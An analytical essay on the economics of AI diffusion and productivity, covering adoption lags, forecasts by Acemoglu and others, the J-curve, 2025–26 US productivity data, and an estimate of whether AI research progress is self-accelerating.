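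The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by some of the people behind *AI 2027*, rejects hours of use as a measure. It notes that Amazon changed retailing even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. It instead favors measuring how much people will pay for AI, which has risen very fast. The objection is reasonable, because hours of use understate the effect of a tool that does a day's work in a minute. Hours are still a useful check on claims about the whole workforce, since most people who use AI for ten minutes a week are probably not giving it a day's work each time.

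### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate how long fifteen technologies took after their invention to reach each of 166 countries. The lag averaged 45 years overall, but it was more than a century for steam and motor ships and well under twenty years for PCs and the internet.

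Good records of when a technology first arrived are rare, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the curve of its use over time. In their model, use climbs steeply at first, because each improved version adds a lot when there are few others, and then flattens towards a steady trend. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must therefore have started recently. The height of the curve depends on other things, such as how rich the country is and how intensively its people use the technology.

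The 45 years is the average time before a country starts to use a technology at all, taken over many countries that were poor or far from the inventor. People sometimes quote it as the time a technology takes to spread through an economy, which is a separate delay. American factories had electric motors almost at once and still took four decades to benefit. AI's lag before first use is very short. People in most countries could open ChatGPT within months of its release, and even counting from AlexNet the wait was about ten years.

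In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries in when a technology arrives has narrowed, while the gap in how much people eventually use it has widened. AI seems to fit this pattern. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. The figures cover one company's product, and Nigerians may prefer a different one, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The fact that a technology reaches a country quickly is therefore little reason to expect its use there to grow quickly.

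### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if the technology improves very quickly, because safety, organisations and regulation each limit how fast people can put it to use.

Their evidence on safety comes from a review of about fifty systems that institutions use to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most of these systems still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods are harder to check. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. Regulators enforce caution in many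 of these fields, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

Outside such fields, how fast AI spreads depends on organisations. A company can give every employee a chatbot in an afternoon, but staff then have to learn which tasks it does well, which mistakes to watch for, and how to fit it into work that other people depend on. Much of the knowledge an organisation relies on exists only in its employees' heads, where an AI system can't read it. Each company may have to work out its own uses, and privacy rules can stop it from sharing what it learns.

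Developers also need real-world experience to improve their products. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and retraining, but this took over twenty years because a car that makes mistakes can kill people. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay in such cases: developers have to wait for the failures that the system will learn from, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects in the meantime.

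Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reads the essay as claiming that each advance in AI must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. If so, the speed of the whole process depends largely on how long each round of deployment takes. The article also raises the possibility that AI could avoid this constraint. An AI that became extremely good at programming might pick up general skills, such as planning, and then need much less feedback to learn other kinds of work.

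The newsletter also argues that earlier software has already sped up many of the steps AI can help with, so those steps are often no longer the bottleneck. Suppose a building permit takes ten weeks, with one week for the architect's paperwork and nine for the city's review. If AI did the paperwork instantly, the process would be only 10 per cent shorter. The newsletter also points to American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems this causes are obvious to everyone.

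Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply the argument to every effect of AI. In May 2026 they pointed out that someone who uses AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

### Reasons to expect faster diffusion

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of that, and many people use it at work against company policy. The Project argues that AI is easy to adopt because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer who knows how to ask a junior colleague for help can ask a language model in much the same way.

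The two sides' figures for doctors vary greatly with the question asked. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, though it apparently covered only doctors who already used such models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American Medical Association, which found that 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The association's figure is the better estimate for the profession as a whole, but it is old by the standards of this technology and a poor guide to what doctors do now.

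The AI Futures Project also disputes that self-driving cars reveal a fixed limit. It argues that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so a system that learned as efficiently as people do would not need twenty years of data. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years judging distances and predicting what other people will do, although a future AI might also start with a broad education. A bigger difficulty is that a system that has learned to drive safely must still be shown to be safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over twelve years. A better model would not shorten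 that test much, but most office work does not require a comparable one.

Appel and colleagues emphasise that AI requires little new equipment, since it runs on computers and networks people already have, and that people can operate it by typing or talking. Electricity took more than thirty years to get from American cities to farms, largely because it needed new power lines. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that instant availability probably made diffusion slightly faster, and they think it explains why AI's spread *feels* so much faster than the internet's did. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the idea of going online before they could afford it, whereas now they have to decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it.

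"Slightly" seems too weak. The cost of equipment delayed electricity in factories and PCs in homes by many years, but most office workers already have the equipment they need to use AI. Removing that delay does not make organisations change any faster, though. Appel and colleagues' own findings on businesses that build Claude into their software suggest that many firms may first need to do expensive work on their data, because AI needs information scattered across the company to do complex tasks.

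Skilled workers had to figure out how to use earlier technologies, and economists have long thought that countries with more educated workers adopt new technology faster for this reason. The economist Anton Korinek suggested to Appel and colleagues that AI could do some of this work itself and so speed up its own adoption. For example, an AI agent can already draft a training manual or write the software that connects a model to a company's records. Korinek's idea is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records how much of a firm's adoption work AI did. AI would help most where firms lack expertise, and would do little to speed up a regulator or win over a manager who doesn't want to lose staff.

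### Observations that would favour each side

Surveys of the whole economy can test Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than the AI Futures Project's. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces using AI, so slow adoption by restaurants and builders would be weak evidence against it. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to remove many obstacles once it can improve itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The following measurements should still help show which view is right about how fast AI spreads through ordinary work.

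| Measurement | Favours slow diffusion | Favours fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours that involve AI | Stays under a tenth while most workers count as users | Rises at least as fast as the number of users |
| Share of firms using AI, on the Census Bureau's current question | Reaches half in the late 2030s | Reaches half by about 2030 |
| Time from the release of a new ability to regular use by most people who could benefit | Several years | Several months |
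| Hospitals, courts and insurers | AI still only advises, and a person approves each decision | Regulators accept decisions without routine human review soon after a capable product appears |

The dates for firms come from extending two past rates in a straight line. Under the current survey question, the share of firms using AI rose by 7 percentage points in eleven months, and at that rate it would pass 50 per cent in early 2030. Computer use among workers rose by about 2.3 points a year between 1984 and 1993, and at that rate the share of firms using AI would not pass 50 per cent until late 2037. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so neither date is a forecast. But a share well below 35 per cent in late 2028 would be hard to reconcile with fast diffusion.

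New firms could make these surveys misleading. A start-up, like a new firm during electrification, has no old procedures to replace. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies from 2026 that found 10 to 20 per cent more new firms in industries where AI can do more of the work of starting a business. If those firms take customers from older ones, AI could eventually do a large share of an industry's work while most existing companies have barely changed. Counting firms would miss this at first, because a start-up with three employees and many AI agents adds only one to the total.

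## Looking for AI in the productivity figures

American workers used AI in about 6 per cent of their working hours in 2025, so its effect on national productivity is probably still small. Some economists estimate how large the effect could become by scaling up the savings from AI on single tasks. Others look for existing effects in companies' results and the national accounts.

### From one task to the whole economy

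The best-known forecast is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, from 2024. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements. If work that makes up 10 per cent of GDP becomes 5 per cent cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.5 per cent more productive. His calculation multiplies four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = exposed share of GDP × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

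Acemoglu used task ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors to estimate that tasks exposed to AI account for about 20 per cent of GDP. He assumed that AI would be worth its cost for 23 per cent of that work within ten years, which left 4.6 per cent of GDP. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over 53 per cent of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

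Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted an early version of the abstract, which gave 0.71 per cent. Acemoglu thought even these figures might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, such as drafting a routine letter. Choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses depends much more on context, and such tasks often have no clear measure of success for an AI system to learn from. His forecast for GDP is a little higher than for productivity, at about 1 per cent over the decade. MIT Sloan contrasts this with the 7 per cent that Goldman Sachs predicted for the world.

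Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated the exercise a year later in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). Arnon changed some of the factors and added a schedule for adoption.

| | Acemoglu (2024) | Arnon (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 23%, rising later |
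| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

Most of the difference in the medium term comes from the first row, because Arnon counted more tasks as exposed to AI than Acemoglu did. The ratings sort tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do at least 90 per cent. Arnon also counted those of which it could do between 50 and 90 per cent, and argues that Acemoglu left them out because he misread the score attached to that group. Including them doubled the exposed share, which by itself doubles the forecast.

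Neither economist had good evidence for the 23 per cent. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied when a firm would save money by using computer vision instead of a worker for visual tasks. Such systems often need expensive setup at each workplace, while a chatbot subscription is cheap, so the figure may be much too low for language models. Acemoglu's estimated gain would rise to about 1.4 per cent if firms automated half of the exposed tasks, and to 2.9 per cent if they automated all of them, which is still under 0.3 percentage points a year.

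Larger forecasts therefore assume that AI will help with more of the economy or save much more on each task. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, made separate projections for 65 American industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. They allow for the Baumol effect: as some industries become more efficient, their prices fall and they take up less of people's spending, so industries that improve slowly gain weight in the total. If AI halved the cost of legal advice but not of haircuts, for example, haircuts could become a larger share of the economy.

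*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a much larger effect. In its experiments on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by a further 8 per cent. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity boost of about 175 per cent per task over the decade, and a gain of about 20 per cent for the economy. The arithmetic is doubtful because it may treat a productivity boost as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175 per cent more productive needs 64 per cent less time for each task, and a cost saving can never exceed 100 per cent. If the paper used 175 per cent as the cost saving in Acemoglu's formula, the other factors must multiply to about 11.4 per cent. With a saving of 64 per cent, the same factors give a gain of about 7 per cent. The two measures are nearly equal for small improvements, but here they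 differ almost threefold.

All four forecasts start from what AI could do, and *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) warns that such measures show what is technically feasible rather than how much workers actually produce. The basic formula also covers only existing tasks. Arnon lists what his version leaves out, including new products, improvements or declines in quality, and AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the effect on research could matter most, and that an estimate without it is a poor guide to AI's total impact. This seems a fair criticism of the broad conclusions people draw from the 0.66 per cent figure, but it doesn't undermine the figure as an estimate of what firms gain by doing today's work more cheaply.

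Arnon projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, then peak at about 0.2 in 2032. If he is right, we shouldn't expect to see AI's effect in the national figures yet.

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can also lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained how this happens in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). New technologies need complementary investment, and much of that investment is the time staff spend redesigning procedures, training each other and trying things out. Accountants record the wages for this time but not the value of what the staff create, so the firm appears to be producing less with the same number of people.

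Suppose a firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, the firm takes five of them off their usual work to rebuild its procedures around AI. In the third year, the five return to their usual work, and the new procedures let everyone produce 8 per cent more.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per worker | Output per worker with the investment included |
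|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0m | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.5m | $0.5m | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $10.8m | – | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 per cent in the first year, although the firm is no less productive, and rises by almost 14 per cent in the third, when the true improvement is 8 per cent. On a graph, the measured figures dip and then climb, roughly like the letter J. Even the 8 per cent somewhat overstates the technology's contribution, since part of it is a return on the $1 million of staff time that the firm invested.

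Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this idea to computers. They estimated that the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure once they included the unrecorded investment that went with hardware and software. Nobody can observe that investment directly, so they inferred it partly from how highly the stock market valued firms that owned a lot of computers. This method could overestimate the investment during a stock-market boom, when optimism raises those valuations.

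The J-curve can also hide only a limited amount of growth. Unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth a year for five years, that share would have to rise by about five percentage points. This is possible, but anyone who uses the J-curve to explain several years of poor figures should be able to show that a very large number of people are working on reorganisation.

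Some firms seem to be on the downward part of the curve. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sorts companies into three groups in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The first group has hired many people to work out how to use AI but has gained little so far, so its productivity has fallen. The second group, which includes most firms, has not yet used AI on a large scale. The third, perhaps 10 per cent of firms, has found out how to use it and gained a lot. Furman expects the other firms to follow, even if the models stop improving.

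### Faster tasks, but not much more output

Experiments on single tasks usually find substantial gains. In studies that Arnon surveys, customer-service agents completed 14 per cent more work with an AI assistant, and software developers completed 26 per cent more tasks. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that less experienced workers tend to benefit most, but that quality can stagnate or get worse when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly. He added that gains on single tasks do not automatically show up in firms' results.

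AI can speed up coding without an equal increase in the software people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. One explanation is that people also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what fails. If writing code took 36 per cent of the time needed to make software, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by about 30 per cent, even with no change in the other steps. This calculation may be too simple, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and more coding activity need not mean more useful code.

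The missing downloads are more worrying for anyone hoping to extrapolate from experiments to the wider economy. A release that nobody uses adds nothing to the economy, however quickly developers wrote it. But new software can take time to gain users, and downloads are a poor measure of programs that a company writes for its own staff.

Economists in the Federal Reserve system surveyed company executives and found that many firms have adopted AI, but mostly in a shallow way, according to *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, an article on the Czech financial news site Patria.cz. The executives reported the largest gains in labour productivity, above 2 per cent, in finance and highly skilled services. Companies like to advertise much larger gains. In the *Financial Times* article *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, Keynes cites a Goldman Sachs compilation of corporate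 claims with an average productivity boost of 32 per cent, but she gives such anecdotes little weight.

The executives' estimates are also opinions, and few companies can measure how much an office worker produces. According to Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*, only about 15 per cent of the short-run gain in the survey came from giving workers more capital. When computers spread in the 1990s, firms raised productivity largely by buying equipment. Today most firms rent AI by subscription and count it as a running cost, while the technology companies own the machines. The benefits for ordinary firms should therefore appear mainly in total factor productivity, which has been the weakest part of the national figures.

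### The dispute over the national figures

US output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised growth figures of 3.2 per cent for 2024 and 2.3 per cent for 2025. Growth has therefore slowed since 2024, while the use of AI has spread. This pattern doesn't fit the view that AI is the main cause of productivity growth, although AI may have contributed while something else slowed growth.

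Revisions to productivity figures are often larger than the AI effect people are looking for. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the second quarter at 1.4 per cent, and in November the bureau raised it to 2.1 per cent. In March the bureau had found that Americans worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. That correction, together with growth in the last quarter of 2025, lifted average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is as much as AI would add at the peak of Arnon's forecast.

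Brynjolfsson was an early believer in an AI boom. In February 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, and that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that spending on data centres might explain the strong GDP growth he cited, and noted that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. An *Economist* article from the same month, which the Indian newspaper Mint republished as *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 per cent. The figure has turned out to be about 2.3 per cent, midway between the two estimates.

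The *Economist* had other explanations for the gap between strong output and weak hiring. Tighter immigration policy had removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. Their departure raises the average without making anyone more productive. Employers had also cut temporary jobs. Keynes adds that uncertainty over tariffs may have made firms reluctant to hire.

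Firms can also get more out of the same staff and machines by working them harder, as they often do when demand is strong. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a productivity measure that tries to remove this effect. That measure grew by only 0.2 per cent in the year to the end of 2025, while ordinary labour productivity grew by 1.8 per cent, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng in July that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026, but that was before the strong third quarter and the revision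 to the second.

The simplest objection to crediting AI with the recent improvement in productivity is timing. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly finishing their analysis by June 2026. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They nevertheless expect AI's effects to be large and lasting. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, is also optimistic about AI and is not surprised by their finding, so sceptics and enthusiasts disagree less about AI's effect so far than one might expect.

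There are some signs of an effect in particular industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector, which includes software publishing and data processing, has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. These firms use AI heavily, but some also sell it, so part of the gain may come from making AI rather than using it, as part of the computer boom came from making chips. Technology firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which would raise output per hour even without AI.

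Keynes describes a broader comparison by economists writing for the St. Louis Fed. They asked workers how much time AI saved them, and compared the answers with each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, relative to its 2015–19 trend. Productivity had grown unusually quickly in the industries whose workers reported saving the most time. Subtracting the earlier trend accounts for the possibility that early adopters were fast-growing industries anyway. It doesn't account for changes that began during the pandemic, such as remote work, which was most common in the same kinds of office that adopted AI early.

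The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so government economists also have to find its effects indirectly. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found in their main model that AI makes industries more productive, although an alternative model qualifies this result.

The *Economist* estimates AI's contribution to productivity by multiplying the share of workers who use AI by how intensively they use it and how much it helps. Realtid's *AI lyfter inte produktiviteten*, a Swedish summary of the article, gives the result as 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points so far. Furman estimates about 0.5 points in total since 2019. Output per hour is now nearly 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the growth rate of 2007–19, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of the improvement. Even that is much more than Arnon's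 schedule allows. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) wrote in November that signs of higher productivity from AI are visible "if you squint", but debatable.

Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* quotes researchers at the San Francisco Fed who think the present may resemble the mid-1990s, and that a boom now under way might become clear only in hindsight. Statisticians eventually more than tripled the official estimate for 1996. But we can't count on a similar revision, because they also revise figures down.

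### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson has bet money against Robert Gordon, the economist who thought the computer's effect on growth was a one-off. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019. Gordon can now win only if growth averages less than about 1 per cent a year from late 2026 until the end of 2029, or if revisions lower the earlier figures. Growth that slow would be unusual, since it averaged 1.5 per cent a year even in the weak period of 2007–19.

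Winning the bet would not show that Brynjolfsson was right about AI, because the bet is about the growth rate, whatever its cause. Nearly three years of the period had passed before ChatGPT appeared. The period also began just before a pandemic that distorted the figures. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* says that the large rise and fall in productivity in those years probably came mostly from changes in who was working and how hard firms used their equipment. Still, both men agreed in advance on a number and a date, which is a merit rare in this debate.

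### Payroll data and the speed of AI's effects

If AI makes workers more productive, firms may need fewer paid hours until they can sell more. Esposito and Zhang built a model of this and compared its predictions with American payrolls up to the first quarter of 2026. In the model, AI's efficiency improves by 50 per cent, and founders need 25 per cent less effort to start a new project. Existing businesses save labour at once but take time to find more customers. Hours recover as those businesses expand and new ones start hiring.

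| How quickly the efficiency gain arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Would payroll data have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | about 4.6% | Yes |
| Over two years | 1.1–1.9%, if existing firms expand slowly | Yes, as a stall in employment |
| Over seven years | 0.23%, after about four years | No |

With about 160 million Americans on payrolls, a 4.6 per cent fall in hours is equivalent to more than 7 million jobs. No such fall occurred, so Esposito and Zhang reject a sudden large gain. A gradual gain would reduce hours by the equivalent of fewer than 400,000 jobs, and hours would return to normal after about seven years. That reduction is far too small to distinguish from the effects of the pandemic recovery and later shocks.

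Comparing industries does not help much either. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 industries to see whether existing workplaces had lost jobs faster in those where more of the work is exposed to language models. For a typical difference in exposure, the more exposed industries lost more jobs, by 1.1 percentage points of their 2019 employment, but the margin of error was 1.9 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. They conclude that payroll data cannot yet distinguish AI that spreads over seven years from AI that has no effect.

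They can reject a sudden gain only by assuming that existing businesses expand slowly. If businesses in the model can sell more immediately, even a sudden improvement lowers hours by only 0.07 per cent, which is too little to detect. The assumption is reasonable, since most firms can't find 50 per cent more customers overnight. Still, the result rules out a large shock to jobs more firmly than a large rise in output.

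Esposito and Zhang expect the effects of gradual diffusion to appear first within occupations, as employers hire fewer beginners for exposed jobs. They cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent in the most exposed occupations, relative to others. But a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours two years after people adopted AI, and ruled out effects larger than 2 per cent. The two results are compatible if employers who need fewer people stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone.

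### When "electricity was slow too" would stop working

When productivity figures disappoint, people often reply that electricity was slow to raise productivity too. For now, that is a fair answer. If AI helped with 6 per cent of work hours, made those hours 25 per cent more productive, and half of that gain became extra output, national output per hour would rise by 0.75 per cent. Over three years, that is 0.25 points a year, which is small enough for a routine revision to the figures to obscure.

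But an explanation that fits poor results this year, next year and in 2050 is no evidence that AI is transformative unless it includes a date by which productivity should rise. The Solow paradox suggests 2036. American productivity growth rose in 1995, fourteen years after the IBM PC made personal computers a mass product, and 2036 is fourteen years after ChatGPT's release. This is a generous deadline, because AI has spread faster than computers did.

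If AI is following the same path as electricity and computers, its effects should appear in firms that have reorganised long before they appear in the national accounts. Some factory owners reported large gains from electric drive nearly twenty years before the national productivity boom, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the benefits of computers in firms grew over five to seven years.

| Prediction from electricity and computers | Result that would count against it | Date |
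|---|---|---|
| Firms that reorganise around AI gain more than firms that only buy access | No clear difference in output per hour between similar firms of each kind | End of 2028 |
| The gains grow as complementary investment matures | Firms that adopted AI in 2024 show no larger gain after seven years than after one | End of 2031 |
| National productivity eventually rises | Output per hour grows by 1.5% a year or less in 2032–36, although AI is used in a fifth of work hours, and the industries that use it most do no better than the rest | End of 2036 |

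These thresholds involve some judgement. A fifth of work hours is enough because, on the same assumptions as before, it would raise output per hour by 2.5 per cent. Over five years that is half a percentage point a year, which should be visible in the figures, especially in the industries that use AI most. Comparing industries also guards against blaming AI for an economy-wide slowdown caused by a recession or a war.

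A rise in national growth would also need checking, because it could come from building data centres alone. Such growth would barely raise total factor productivity and would probably fade when the building stopped. A Federal Reserve (2026) note from July proposes public indicators to show whether AI's effects remain confined to investment or have begun to reach the labour market and productivity.

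AI might also fail the national test because people never use it for as much as a fifth of their work. Defenders could then correctly say that AI had not been used enough for a fair test of its effect on productivity, but they would have to explain why so many firms had found little use for it fourteen years after ChatGPT.

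## Testing whether AI progress is compounding

Thompson doubted that history is a guide to AI because AI might learn to improve itself. The usual objection is that engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and machinists use machine tools to make better machine tools. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) agree that such feedback loops are common. AI that builds better AI is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but the loosest definitions of that term could cover almost any technology in history. They therefore study a narrower phenomenon they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

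Computer chips helped engineers design better chips for decades without meeting that standard. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. They found that each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is an average increase of roughly 14 per cent per doubling. With a constant number of researchers, chips would have improved more and more slowly, even though the engineers had ever better computers.

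### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Higher efficiency affects the search for further improvements in two ways. It has a direct effect, because earlier discoveries give researchers something to build on but also use up the easy ideas. It also has an effect through AI capability, because better algorithms produce a more capable model on the same computers, and researchers can use that model to find more improvements. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Elasticities along a chain multiply, and separate routes add up:

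total elasticity = direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

Progress accelerates by itself if the total elasticity is above one. The growth rate of efficiency is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached, so it rises when a 1 per cent increase in the level raises the yearly improvement by more than 1 per cent. For a total elasticity of *E*, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power of *E* − 1.

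| Total elasticity | Growth rate after one doubling of efficiency | After five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% lower | Half the original rate |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 15% higher | Twice the original rate |

If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, the figures from Bloom and his co-authors imply an elasticity of about 0.8 for chips.

A fairly small change in how researchers use AI could raise the total above one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct effect is 0.5, that 1 per cent more efficiency makes a model 2 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.9, so progress slows. If researchers then hand over more of their work to AI, and the 0.2 rises to 0.35, the total becomes 1.2, so progress speeds up.

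The total can also fall back. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once AI has used up these gains, progress depends on the parts it cannot yet improve.

### An estimate from September 2026

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

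return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes computing power for experiments as well as staff. Assuming that efficiency and effort both triple each year, the return is 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Past models with three times as much training compute (the computing power used to train a model) scored about 7 points higher. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop can then sustain itself only if a 7-point gain triples research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would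 meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly, so they made a rough estimate from the previous year and a half. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped software engineers, and one influential trial found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff said in 2026 that they produced about four times as much with Claude as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

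Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback loop seemed to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough, and changing one assumption at a time confirms this.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
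| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff provide only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The tenfold figure, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, would reverse the conclusion. It covers every stage of building a model, while the threefold figure covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

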